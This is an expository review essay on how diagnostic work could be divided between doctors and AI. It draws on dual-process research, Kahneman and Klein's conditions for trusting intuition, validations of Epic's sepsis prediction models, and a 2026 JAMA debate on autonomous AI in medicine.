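Fast recognition can be surprisingly accurate. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing each image for a fifth of a second. Studies led by Geoffrey Norman and Jonathan Sherbino found that quick diagnoses of written cases were right at least as often as slow ones. Those studies compared different doctors, so the faster doctors may have been better diagnosticians.

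Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, removed that explanation by comparing each doctor's performance across cases. They gave eight written cases to 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents took an average of 115 seconds on cases they got right and 129 seconds on cases they got wrong. This counts against using slowness as a sign of careful, accurate thought, but it doesn't prove that speed is harmless, because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and more likely to be diagnosed correctly.

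The same experiment contains a weak hint in the other direction. Staal's group tried to induce availability bias by first showing residents similar-looking cases with other diagnoses. The attempt failed overall, but a few residents did give the diagnosis from the earlier cases. Those answers took 115 seconds, the same as correct answers, while other mistakes took 136 seconds. With only 28 residents in that group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, biased errors feel as easy as correct recognition, while other errors come from struggling.

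Experiments that hurry doctors have had mixed results. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes one in which researchers made some of 42 physicians believe they were falling behind schedule. Those physicians answered faster but less accurately. In another experiment, with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, researchers encouraged one group to consider each case carefully. They gave the other group less time and told it to imagine working quickly in an emergency department. The review lists this study among those that did not reproduce the loss of accuracy. Experience mattered more, since the emergency physicians diagnosed better than the less experienced doctors.

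Interruptions should be a sharper test, because deliberation depends on working memory and an interruption fills it with something else. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with residents in Saudi Arabia. In the second, 78 residents read a case. Some were interrupted halfway by a request, such as an intern's question about another patient, and then continued without being able to reread the first part. They scored 0.95 on average, and the uninterrupted residents scored 0.94. The other two experiments, with 42 and 30 residents, found no loss of accuracy either, and Sandra Monteiro's group had earlier found that interruptions slowed doctors down but did not make them less accurate. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that doctors usually have enough mental capacity left to recover. Experiments this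 small could miss a modest effect, but they should have detected a large one.

In *Deep Medicine*, Topol (2019) acknowledged that the limited research so far had not shown that doctors become more accurate when they consciously slow down.

### The reply from Croskerry's side

Croskerry and others who stress bias can fairly object that these experiments leave out most of what goes wrong in a hospital. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* reports that Croskerry counted more than forty biases, many of them emotional, and a resident has no reason to dislike a fictional patient. Written cases also hide premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis too early. Somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests, so participants cannot make the mistake of failing to ask the next question, which may be the most common cause of premature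 closure on a ward.

Studies of real errors seem to support this case more strongly. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) reports that retrospective studies found cognitive causes in about three-quarters of diagnostic errors. In one study of 100 cases, reviewers attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge and the vast majority to flawed reasoning.

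But reviewers who know how a case ended can easily see bias in it. One doctor in that study diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high white cell count, though the count had been stable and came from myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers decided the doctor had given the count too much weight. Mamede and colleagues point out that the doctor may not have known that the syndrome can look like this. If so, the missing knowledge led to the faulty weighting, and a file review cannot separate the two.

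In their own experiment, 62 residents first judged the plausibility of diagnoses for one set of cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases from the first set but had other causes. Finally, they took a test of how well they knew the features that separate lookalike diseases, with at most two seconds to say whether a given finding belonged to a given disease. Residents in the upper half on this test gave the misleading earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.35 of the four lookalike cases, compared with 0.97 for the lower half. The two halves had similar experience and spent almost the same time on these cases, about 79 seconds each, so knowledge rather than longer thought apparently protected the upper half.

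This result is limited because the planted cases did not increase such errors across all the residents, and the increase within the weaker half narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also measured deliberation by time, though a doctor can deliberate well or badly in 79 seconds. Still, the finding is consistent with *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a trial with 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. A week before the attempt to bias them, the residents practised on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing the possible diagnoses and receiving feedback. Mamede's group reports that this training in disease knowledge made physicians less susceptible to the bias.

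Attempts to improve the process of thinking have done less well. Some teachers lecture on biases and how to notice them in one's own thinking. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, which supports the bias explanation, cites a study in which final-year students who had received such teaching did better on five cases built around common biases. The students were not randomly assigned, and the cases favoured those who had been taught about the biases they tested. Sánchez finds the benefits of debiasing inconsistent overall and concludes that bias and missing knowledge contribute to error to a similar degree.

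In structured reflection, a doctor not only slows down but also tests each candidate diagnosis in turn, looking for findings that contradict it, including expected symptoms that are absent. Mamede and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reflecting on first diagnoses tended to counteract availability bias, and Shimizu reports that reflection helps in complicated cases. Teaching the habit is harder. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents who learned the method by explaining it on video diagnosed no more accurately afterwards than a control group, although 11 of the 17 analysed videos described the procedure perfectly.

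On this evidence, a machine that only makes doctors pause would probably help less than hoped. One that supplied a fact the doctor was missing, such as that a raised white count can be long-standing, could do better. Sánchez likewise expects AI to help most when it gives doctors relevant knowledge and helps them choose between hypotheses without adding to their mental load, but found no study that tests this directly.

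The timing of the check is a separate problem. If the doctor decides when to consult the machine, she has to sense when she is wrong. Staal's residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but they wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be chance. A check used only when the doctor has doubts would therefore miss about a third of such errors. If the check ran on every patient, most of the work for both machine and doctor would go to diagnoses that were already correct.

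### One decision, two kinds of thinking

Like the rule of automating recognition, this proposal requires someone to tell the two kinds of thinking apart. Researchers who run the experiments doubt that anyone can do this in practice. Staal and colleagues regard the separation as mainly theoretical because clinicians mix the two at work, and Taylor and colleagues make the same point about emergency departments.

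Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, wrote a formula for such a blend. They start from an older idea in decision theory, the treatment threshold. Suppose a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the tests are inconclusive. Drugs that thin the blood can save her patient's life if he has a clot, and can cause dangerous bleeding whether he has one or not. At some probability of disease, treating and not treating are equally good. Above this threshold she should treat. If she only calculates, the threshold is

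T₂ = 1 / (1 + B₂ / H₂)

where B₂ is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H₂ the net harm of treating one who does not. The greater the benefit relative to the harm, the less certain she needs to be.

In the model, System 1 departs from this calculation in two ways. It ignores how probable an outcome is and registers only that it is possible, so "he has a clot" and "he has no clot" each count for one half. It also values outcomes by the regret she expects to feel if her choice turns out wrong. The blended threshold, in the notation of the later study that tested it, is

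T = T₂ × (1 + γ / (2(1 − γ)) × (H₁ / H₂) × (1 − B₁ / H₁))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B₂ | Benefit of treatment according to published evidence | 17.5 percentage points: 25% die untreated, 7.5% with heparin |
| H₂ | Harm of treatment according to published evidence | 5 points: the risk of life-threatening bleeding in a frail patient |
| B₁ | Benefit as the doctor feels it: her regret if she leaves a clot untreated | 15 points |
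| H₁ | Harm as she feels it: her regret if she treats needlessly | 25 points |
| γ (gamma) | The share of System 1 in the decision, from 0 to 1 | 0.77 |

By calculation alone, B₂ / H₂ is 3.5 and the threshold is 1 / 4.5, or 22%. But her last patient on these drugs bled badly, and she now feels the potential harm more strongly than the benefit. With γ at 0.77, γ / (2(1 − γ)) is 0.77 / 0.46, or about 1.67. H₁ / H₂ is 5, and 1 − B₁ / H₁ is 0.4. Multiplying the three gives 3.35, so the blended threshold is 22.2% × (1 + 3.35), or about 97%, and she will treat only if she is almost certain of a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues specify only the ten-point gap between felt harm and felt benefit. The values of 25 and 15 used here are illustrative, and any other pair ten points apart gives the same result.

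The threshold is very sensitive to γ. With the same feelings, a γ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 44%, so she would treat a patient with a 50% chance of a clot. At 0.77 she would not treat that patient, and from 0.78 upwards the threshold exceeds 100% and she never treats anyone. If she instead felt the benefit to be ten points larger than the harm, a γ of 0.5 would lower the threshold to zero, and she would treat every patient in whom she suspected a clot.

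Most experts at the time recommended treatment above 95%, close to the result for γ = 0.77. The researchers chose that value, so the match shows only that the model can represent such behaviour. They also don't think the calculated answer is obviously right. In their most favourable scenario, it would have doctors treat anyone with more than a 1.6% chance of a clot, and they warn that following such thresholds throughout medicine would cause an explosion of wasteful treatment. They see intuition as a way to limit this, so a machine that supplied only the calculation would remove that restraint.

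Two years later, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the model on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Each decided whether to treat in six written cases, three about lung clots and three about acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The survey gave them the published benefits and harms, and the probability above which treatment was justified. When the researchers raised the risk of harm in a clot case, only 16 of the 41 would still treat, even though the patient's 50% chance of a clot was above the calculated threshold.

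The blended threshold predicted the decisions best overall. The odds that it agreed with a physician's choice were 2.61 times those for the calculated threshold and 1.75 times those for one based on regret alone. (The paper reverses these two ratios, but its confidence intervals fit only this order.) The advantage varied by case. In the riskiest leukaemia case, the blended threshold matched 40 of the 41 decisions and the calculated threshold matched 8, but in the safest clot case the calculated threshold matched all 41 and the blended one only 30. The researchers did not observe how much anyone deliberated, but worked out γ from the gap between the calculated threshold and the one implied by each physician's own ratings of regret. The study is therefore decent evidence that felt harms and benefits affect decisions even when doctors have the figures in front of them, but much weaker evidence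 that two separate processes are responsible.

If the model is even roughly right, a single decision, such as whether to give a blood thinner, mixes System 1 and System 2 thinking, so no rule can assign it to one or the other. A hospital could instead divide the work within the decision. Software could estimate the probability of a clot and look up B₂ and H₂, while the doctor judges how far the published figures apply to this patient. If her estimate of harm is higher than the published figure, she may be reacting to the last patient's bleeding, which is irrelevant, or she may have noticed that this patient is unsteady on his feet and likely to fall, which matters. Both enter the formula as H₁, and no calculation from the published figures can separate them. A useful check would show her how far her own threshold is from the calculated one and let her work out which reason explains the difference.

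## The case for judging the environment, and the limits set by tacit expertise

A doctor who feels that a blood thinner is too dangerous for a patient may have noticed something about him, or she may still be thinking of the last patient who bled. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people have no inner signal that separates sound intuitions from faulty ones, and that confidence is a poor guide. They advise looking at the setting where the person learned to judge. The doctor's intuition deserves trust if that setting could have taught her to judge well and she has spent long enough in it.

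The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had expected to disagree about intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who decide well without comparing options. A commander usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if he foresaw trouble. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments that exposed errors of intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could tell how the candidate would do. He went on feeling sure even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. After several years of joint work, the two concluded that they had mostly been studying different kinds of setting.

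### Regular cues and practice with feedback

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of stored information that provides the answer. This requires a setting with valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, even if nobody can name them. The expert also has to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

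A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, and a baby with an infection probably shows signs before she is plainly ill, so fire commanders and nurses can learn to spot these signs. Public information is unlikely to predict a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect it, so a trader's hunch deserves little trust however long he has traded. Cues can be valid without giving certainty, as in poker, where players improve with practice even though good bets often lose.

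Medicine offers many valid cues, but feedback is inconsistent. An emergency doctor who sends a man home with "muscle pain" may never hear that he went to another hospital two days later with a heart attack. She can see thousands of such patients without learning what she misses. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform poorly, and physicians and nurses appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in professional life. A doctor might be excellent at diagnosing rashes but poor at predicting which patients will take their tablets, and feel equally sure of both judgments.

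The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "wicked" if people learn the wrong lesson from its feedback. His example is a physician of the early twentieth century who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true.

Milder versions are easy to find. Suppose a doctor mistakes herpes simplex for shingles. The blisters heal within weeks whichever virus caused them, and the antiviral drugs for shingles also work against herpes simplex, so the patient gets better and the doctor remembers a successful diagnosis of shingles. The same problem arises on a larger scale with antibiotics for newborns. Sokol and colleagues cite estimates that more than 98% of newborns treated for possible infection get antibiotics they don't need,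 or get them for too long. A doctor who treats all these babies sees nearly all of them recover, and learns almost nothing about which ones were infected.

### When a formula does better than an expert

The same analysis predicts where an algorithm will beat a person. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or another mechanical rule. The formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

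Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas outperformed experts because most of the tasks offered only weak cues, not because the experts were inept, as is usually concluded. Statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, and a formula then applies them consistently, whereas a person who sees the same case twice often gives two different answers. Machines also do better when cues are so reliable that almost every judgement is right, because people's attention lapses. Between these extremes, where cues are good and feedback is quick, Kahneman and Klein expect people to find most of the useful cues.

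This divides medical work differently from either of the rules based on fast and slow thinking. Grading thousands of nearly identical retinal photographs suits a machine because human graders get tired. Predicting which patients will be readmitted within a month may also suit one, because nobody does it well and a formula would at least be consistent. Neither conclusion depends on whether the person doing the work relies on quick recognition or deliberation.

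One part of the argument is out of date. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein wrote that these comparisons had not found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that an algorithm used. Programs that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from electrocardiogram patterns no doctor had described now seem to use such a cue. Kahneman and Klein's claim was about simple cues, whereas these patterns are faint and spread over the whole tracing. Still, machines can also have an advantage where cues are highly valid but people can't perceive them.

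Klein's colleagues, who study experts at work, distrust formulas, and Kahneman accepts their point that the conditions for building a good one are strict:

- The designers are confident that they have listed the right variables.
- They have a reliable, measurable outcome to predict.
- They have a body of similar cases.
- The benefit justifies the cost.
- Conditions are unlikely to change in a way that makes the formula obsolete.

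Both men want people to go on supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, partly to notice when conditions change.

### A stable world and a structured task

In *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, Sokol and colleagues use these ideas to argue that a task should be automated, fully or partly, only where the setting is regular enough. This requires a stable world and a structured task. In a stable world, the available observations are enough to predict what will happen, and the relationship between them doesn't shift unexpectedly. These definitions are general, but medicine has examples of each.

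| Kind of task | Definition | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | A well-defined problem with one best answer, which someone could in principle find | Whether a unit of donated blood is compatible with the patient's |
| Semi-structured | Several workable answers, each with advantages and drawbacks on known criteria | Which drug to try first for high blood pressure in a man who also has diabetes and gout |
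| Unstructured | No answer that everyone would accept, because it depends on personal preferences | Whether a woman whose motor neurone disease is weakening her breathing should go on a ventilator |

For the man with high blood pressure, a thiazide diuretic could bring on his gout. An ACE inhibitor would help protect his kidneys but might give him a cough, and a calcium channel blocker might make his ankles swell. A program can rank these drugs once someone has decided how much a cough matters compared with swollen ankles. Sokol and colleagues doubt that such tasks suit full automation, because programs tend to give one "optimal" answer and here there probably isn't one. They also worry that confident recommendations would discourage doctors from trying alternatives that might prove better in the long run.

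An environment can meet the stability requirement even if its cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein's best case for replacing people is the approval of personal loans, where the cues are weak because few borrowers default. The formula works because it consistently uses the some information that weak cues still carry. Sokol and colleagues expect simple, transparent formulas to do as well as complex programs or better when the world is changing, and they give the prediction of heart attack risk as an example.

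This test is more practical than rules based on kinds of thinking, because a hospital can apply it without knowing how a doctor is thinking. It also handles repeat prescriptions correctly, because checking a dose against a kidney test is structured and fairly stable, even though it takes deliberation.

However, it can take years to discover whether a setting is regular. Kahneman and Klein recall Philip Tetlock's study of experts' long-term political forecasts. Nobody could be sure of the result when he began, but fifteen years later it was clear that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. A task can also look structured until someone tries to write down the right answers.

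### Sepsis

Sokol and colleagues use sepsis, especially in children, as their test case. In sepsis, the body injures itself while responding to an infection. It kills an estimated ten million people or more a year, and doctors try to treat it before organs fail. A program that gave a few hours' warning would be valuable, and whether a patient has sepsis seems to be a yes-or-no question.

But doctors disagree about what counts as sepsis. The current international definition for children requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with damage to organs such as the lungs or heart, which doctors measure on a points scale. Sokol and colleagues object that "suspected infection" in practice means a doctor ordered a microbiological test, and doctors order too many of these. They also argue that waiting for organ damage is like refusing to diagnose cancer until it has spread. No accepted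 definition covers patients who seem to have sepsis but whose cultures grow nothing.

Programs add a difficulty of their own when they treat an illness as a series of separate moments. Two children may have the same temperature, pulse and blood results at noon, though one was much sicker yesterday and is nearly ready to go home, while the other was well yesterday and will need intensive care tonight. A program given only the noon figures must make the same prediction for both, so it needs the earlier figures too. Sokol and colleagues think this matters especially in sepsis, because it appears as a change in a patient's condition rather than as a particular state.

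The best-known attempt to predict sepsis came from Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect.

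Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. These figures imply that it caught only about a third of the cases.

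Most of the gap came from the labels, the "right answers" from which the model learned. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had defined sepsis by hospitals' billing and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although, as Singh says, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Its inputs also included antibiotics, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognised the disease. The Michigan group used a different definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh says that the two sides define sepsis and its onset differently, and he doesn't accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Such a difference in definitions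 could not arise in a structured task.

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested tuned versions in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned version in three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

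| Study | Model | AUROC, one score per visit | AUROC, counting every score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | Original | 0.63 | 0.72 (next 24 hours) to 0.76 (next 4 hours) | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | New, tuned to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | New, untuned | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% |

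Wong's group ran the new model and the original on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site. So machines can improve at predicting sepsis, and better labels and local tuning probably account for some of the gain. But the cues are not the same everywhere. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a patient with a score of 25 would have set off the alarm only in the first.

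The new model looks better in the first AUROC column than in the second, and Tuttle and colleagues explain why. The model recalculates its score every fifteen minutes, but researchers usually judge it by one score per visit. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle's group used the highest score from the eight hours before, which excluded any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole visit, but half of those visits lasted less than five hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. When the researchers counted every score, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. They then simulated a common remedy, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later true one. Tuning seems to help, since Wong's tuned versions did much better on every score, but those hospitals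 would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next twelve hours.

The labels also still depend on doctors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Untreated cases, in which a warning would have helped most, therefore don't appear in the data. An alert may also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which helps to confirm the case, much as the typhoid doctor's examinations confirmed his hunches. Wong and colleagues raise this problem and point out that sepsis was no more common after the switch to the new model. This is only partly reassuring, because the original model was already sending alerts. Tuttle's hospitals provide better evidence, because the new model ran silently there and its alerts could not have influenced anyone. Its AUROC of 0.86 per visit suggests that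 the good results on that measure are mostly genuine.

Under Sokol and colleagues' test, a sepsis model can reasonably flag patients for a nurse to reassess, but it should not start antibiotics on its own.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The most skilled people in a setting may be unable to say which cues they use. The classic account of such knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs with some blotches between them, and thinks the radiologist is making up the rest. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the lungs, and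 eventually the signs of disease.

Polanyi also discussed an apparent exception. Police can give a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which she assembles a likeness of a face she could not have described. So she can communicate what she knows, given the right tools. But Polanyi replied that before she saw the pictures she knew more than she could tell, and that she still cannot say how she matches them against her memory.

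Studies of nurses in neonatal intensive care support both points. Around 1990, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could identify babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers then stopped asking for general explanations and took the nurses through particular babies they remembered. According to Kahneman and Klein, this produced a range of cues and patterns, some of them new to the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The team also planned to have experienced and novice nurses judge whether the resulting profile was valid and useful, according to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Crandall and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training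 programme, which spread widely.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the interview method in detail. Militello, who worked at Klein's company, used it to study necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and is fatal in 20% to 40% of cases. Its early signs are hard to interpret because nearly every baby in intensive care shows some of them at some point. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 with one to three years in neonatal intensive care, for up to two hours each.

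The interviewer asked each nurse to recall a baby whom she had correctly suspected of having the disease. Together they drew a timeline of the case, and the interviewer asked what the nurse had seen, suspected and done at each point. The interviewer then asked about a case in which her hunch was wrong and one in which she missed the early signs. Militello's team divided the accounts at the 117 points where a nurse's view of the baby changed, and coded the cues she mentioned, how worried she was and what she did. A second coder checked a sample. The two coders agreed well about the cues and the level of worry, but less well about what the nurses had done.

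Textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones, but the interviews gave something closer to a procedure. If a baby has one or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, the nurse becomes slightly suspicious and looks for more. If two or more occur with signs of general infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she will usually call a doctor, who may stop the feeds. A hard or discoloured belly, or visible blood, means the baby needs immediate attention. Nurses also judged each sign in light of the particular baby, and checked the chart for a harmless explanation before worrying.

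So experts can, with the right help, explain a good deal of what they can't tell an interviewer straight away. The method has since spread, though slowly. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a conference review, found eight nursing studies that had used it. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined it with a search for expert consensus to design training in spotting sepsis in adults. The developer of the Newborn Scale of Sepsis, writing in American Nurse, went further by turning observations into a score, with eight clinical signs and five laboratory results, to help inexperienced nurses.

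This evidence has limits. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't accurately report why they made a decision, so the cues drawn from the interviews are the researcher's inferences. Remembered cases also can't show how often the nurses' hunches were right. Militello was surprised to find few differences between her two groups, and suggests that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies. The interviews may also have missed whatever distinguishes the most experienced nurses. The nurses did break down much of what they saw for the interviewers, but one item on Militello's final list of infection signs is simply the "look of the baby". They did not break that down further, just as the witness could not explain the sense that a picture of a nose was the right one.

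A related worry among doctors who work with AI is that it will displace the part of diagnosis they can't put into words. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about melanoma and concluded that diagnosing it combines prediction with judgement. A doctor working alone moves back and forth between the two, so an uneasy feeling about a mole can send her back for another look. When a program makes the prediction, the process becomes more linear, with the machine predicting and the expert then judging. They insist that the expert's judgement remains critical, because decisions also draw on intuition, emotion, creativity and values.

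Interviews can show what dermatologists want from AI, but not whether an expert's final judgement makes the diagnosis more accurate. Eleven of the 17 worked at the clinic where Göndöcs was operational director, which gave her access but may also have influenced their answers. Judgement also covers several things that limit machines in different ways. Suppose a program rates a mole as low risk and the dermatologist removes it anyway. She may have seen something she can't name. The patient may have told her that it started itching last month, which the photograph doesn't show. Or the patient's sister may have died of melanoma, and he would rather have a scar than the worry. In that case the dermatologist is acting on his values, and a better prediction wouldn't change her mind.

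### Which limits remain for a machine that learns from examples

Knowledge that nobody can put into words was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write the rules. It is a much smaller one for machine learning, since a doctor who can't say how she recognises shingles can still label photographs of it. Lewis Goldberg gave a simple demonstration more than fifty years ago. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, without having to explain their decisions. For each clinician, he estimated statistically how much weight she gave each of the test's 11 scales, and built a formula that imitated her. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician it imitated, apparently because it applied her policy more consistently than she did.

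But a formula of this kind removes only the inconsistency in a clinician's judgments. If all the clinicians share a mistake, the formula will repeat it, and Epic's first model, whose labels came from doctors' actions, shows how easily that happens. To do better than the experts, a program needs answers that don't come from them, such as the pathologist's report on a mole after its removal. There may also be no way to get an explanation of what the program has learned, in which case the knowledge is tacit in the machine instead of the doctor, and the doctor has no reasons to check. For this reason Sokol and colleagues prefer models whose workings people can follow from the start.

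**Cues missing from the record** set a harder limit. If the chart leaves out a baby's colour and how it moves when a nurse lifts it, more examples don't help. The nurse's concern can still reach the data indirectly, when she calls a doctor who orders a culture. A program trained on such charts may then appear to predict the infection when it has only detected her reaction.

Better recording can shrink this limit. Sokol and colleagues cite work on predicting infection in newborns from their heart rhythm, breathing and movement, with the movement estimated from the electrocardiogram. That would capture part of what the nurses meant by a change in activity. A program that takes the patient's history itself would add what patients say, though not how they look. Nurses could also enter their level of concern, so that the "look of the baby" could be used without anyone having to explain it. Someone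 still has to guess which missing cues are worth recording, and interviews like Militello's are a good way to do that. She suggested that electronic charts should graph changes over time and highlight values outside the expected range, which would also help to tell apart the two children with identical results at noon.

**Knowledge that nobody has yet collected as data** is the most temporary of these limits, but collecting it can be slow and expensive. The facts may be scattered across the records of a hundred hospitals that have each seen a disease twice. In childhood sepsis, for example, Sokol and colleagues count six age groups whose bodies respond differently, and most of the published models deal with adults. More data on adults would not fill this gap, because some of the signs the neonatal nurses relied on mean the opposite in an adult.

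## The case for assigning tasks by measured performance

A hospital deciding whether software should read its chest X-rays could test the options directly. It would give the same X-rays to radiologists working alone, to the software alone, and to radiologists who can see the software's answers. Then it would compare all three sets of readings with the best available diagnosis and adopt whichever arrangement did best. On this view, the hospital doesn't need to know whether reading an X-ray is recognition or deliberation, or whether radiologists' experience has taught them to judge well. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert are only a way to guess at results until someone measures them.

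If software does best alone, assigning tasks by measured performance means that nobody should correct its answers, a conclusion most doctors resist.

### The *JAMA* argument

Four writers argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that much of medicine is heading that way. They are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal. The Khoslas have money at stake. Vinod has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company where Neal is chief executive, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

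In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the four oppose the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which both want AI to stay in a supporting role. They also oppose the physician Robert Wachter, who in his book *A Giant Leap* expects AI-aided physicians to provide the highest tier of care and AI alone to be the "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to come out on top. They argue that language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

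- eliciting medically relevant information
- establishing a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition
- specifying diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

The list does not follow the division between recognition and deliberation. It includes working out what might be wrong with the tired woman, a task Safavi-Naini and colleagues would leave to her doctor.

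Some of the evidence for the list is weaker than it looks. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists, but the internists saw only 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, unlike in normal practice. The insulin trial is better evidence because it involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. However, adjusting a dose towards a measured target is about as structured as medical tasks get, so most of the other approaches would also let a machine do it.

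The four authors' more original claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so keeping a human "in the loop" to oversee it is likely to lower its accuracy. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but made results significantly worse than the AI's alone where the AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. That is weaker support for their claim, since a doctor who adds nothing takes time and money but does no harm.

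They cite chess as a precedent, writing that by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and programs. They give two reasons why medicine might go the same way. First, people tend to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, appears in about 75% of studies of the subject and is strongest among experts. Second, doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI.

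Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the four's forecast that autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Epocrates reports their conclusion that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable". They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients, that a few recent studies still found physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features, and that no robot can yet deliver a baby or perform a colonoscopy by itself.

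### The arithmetic of overriding a machine

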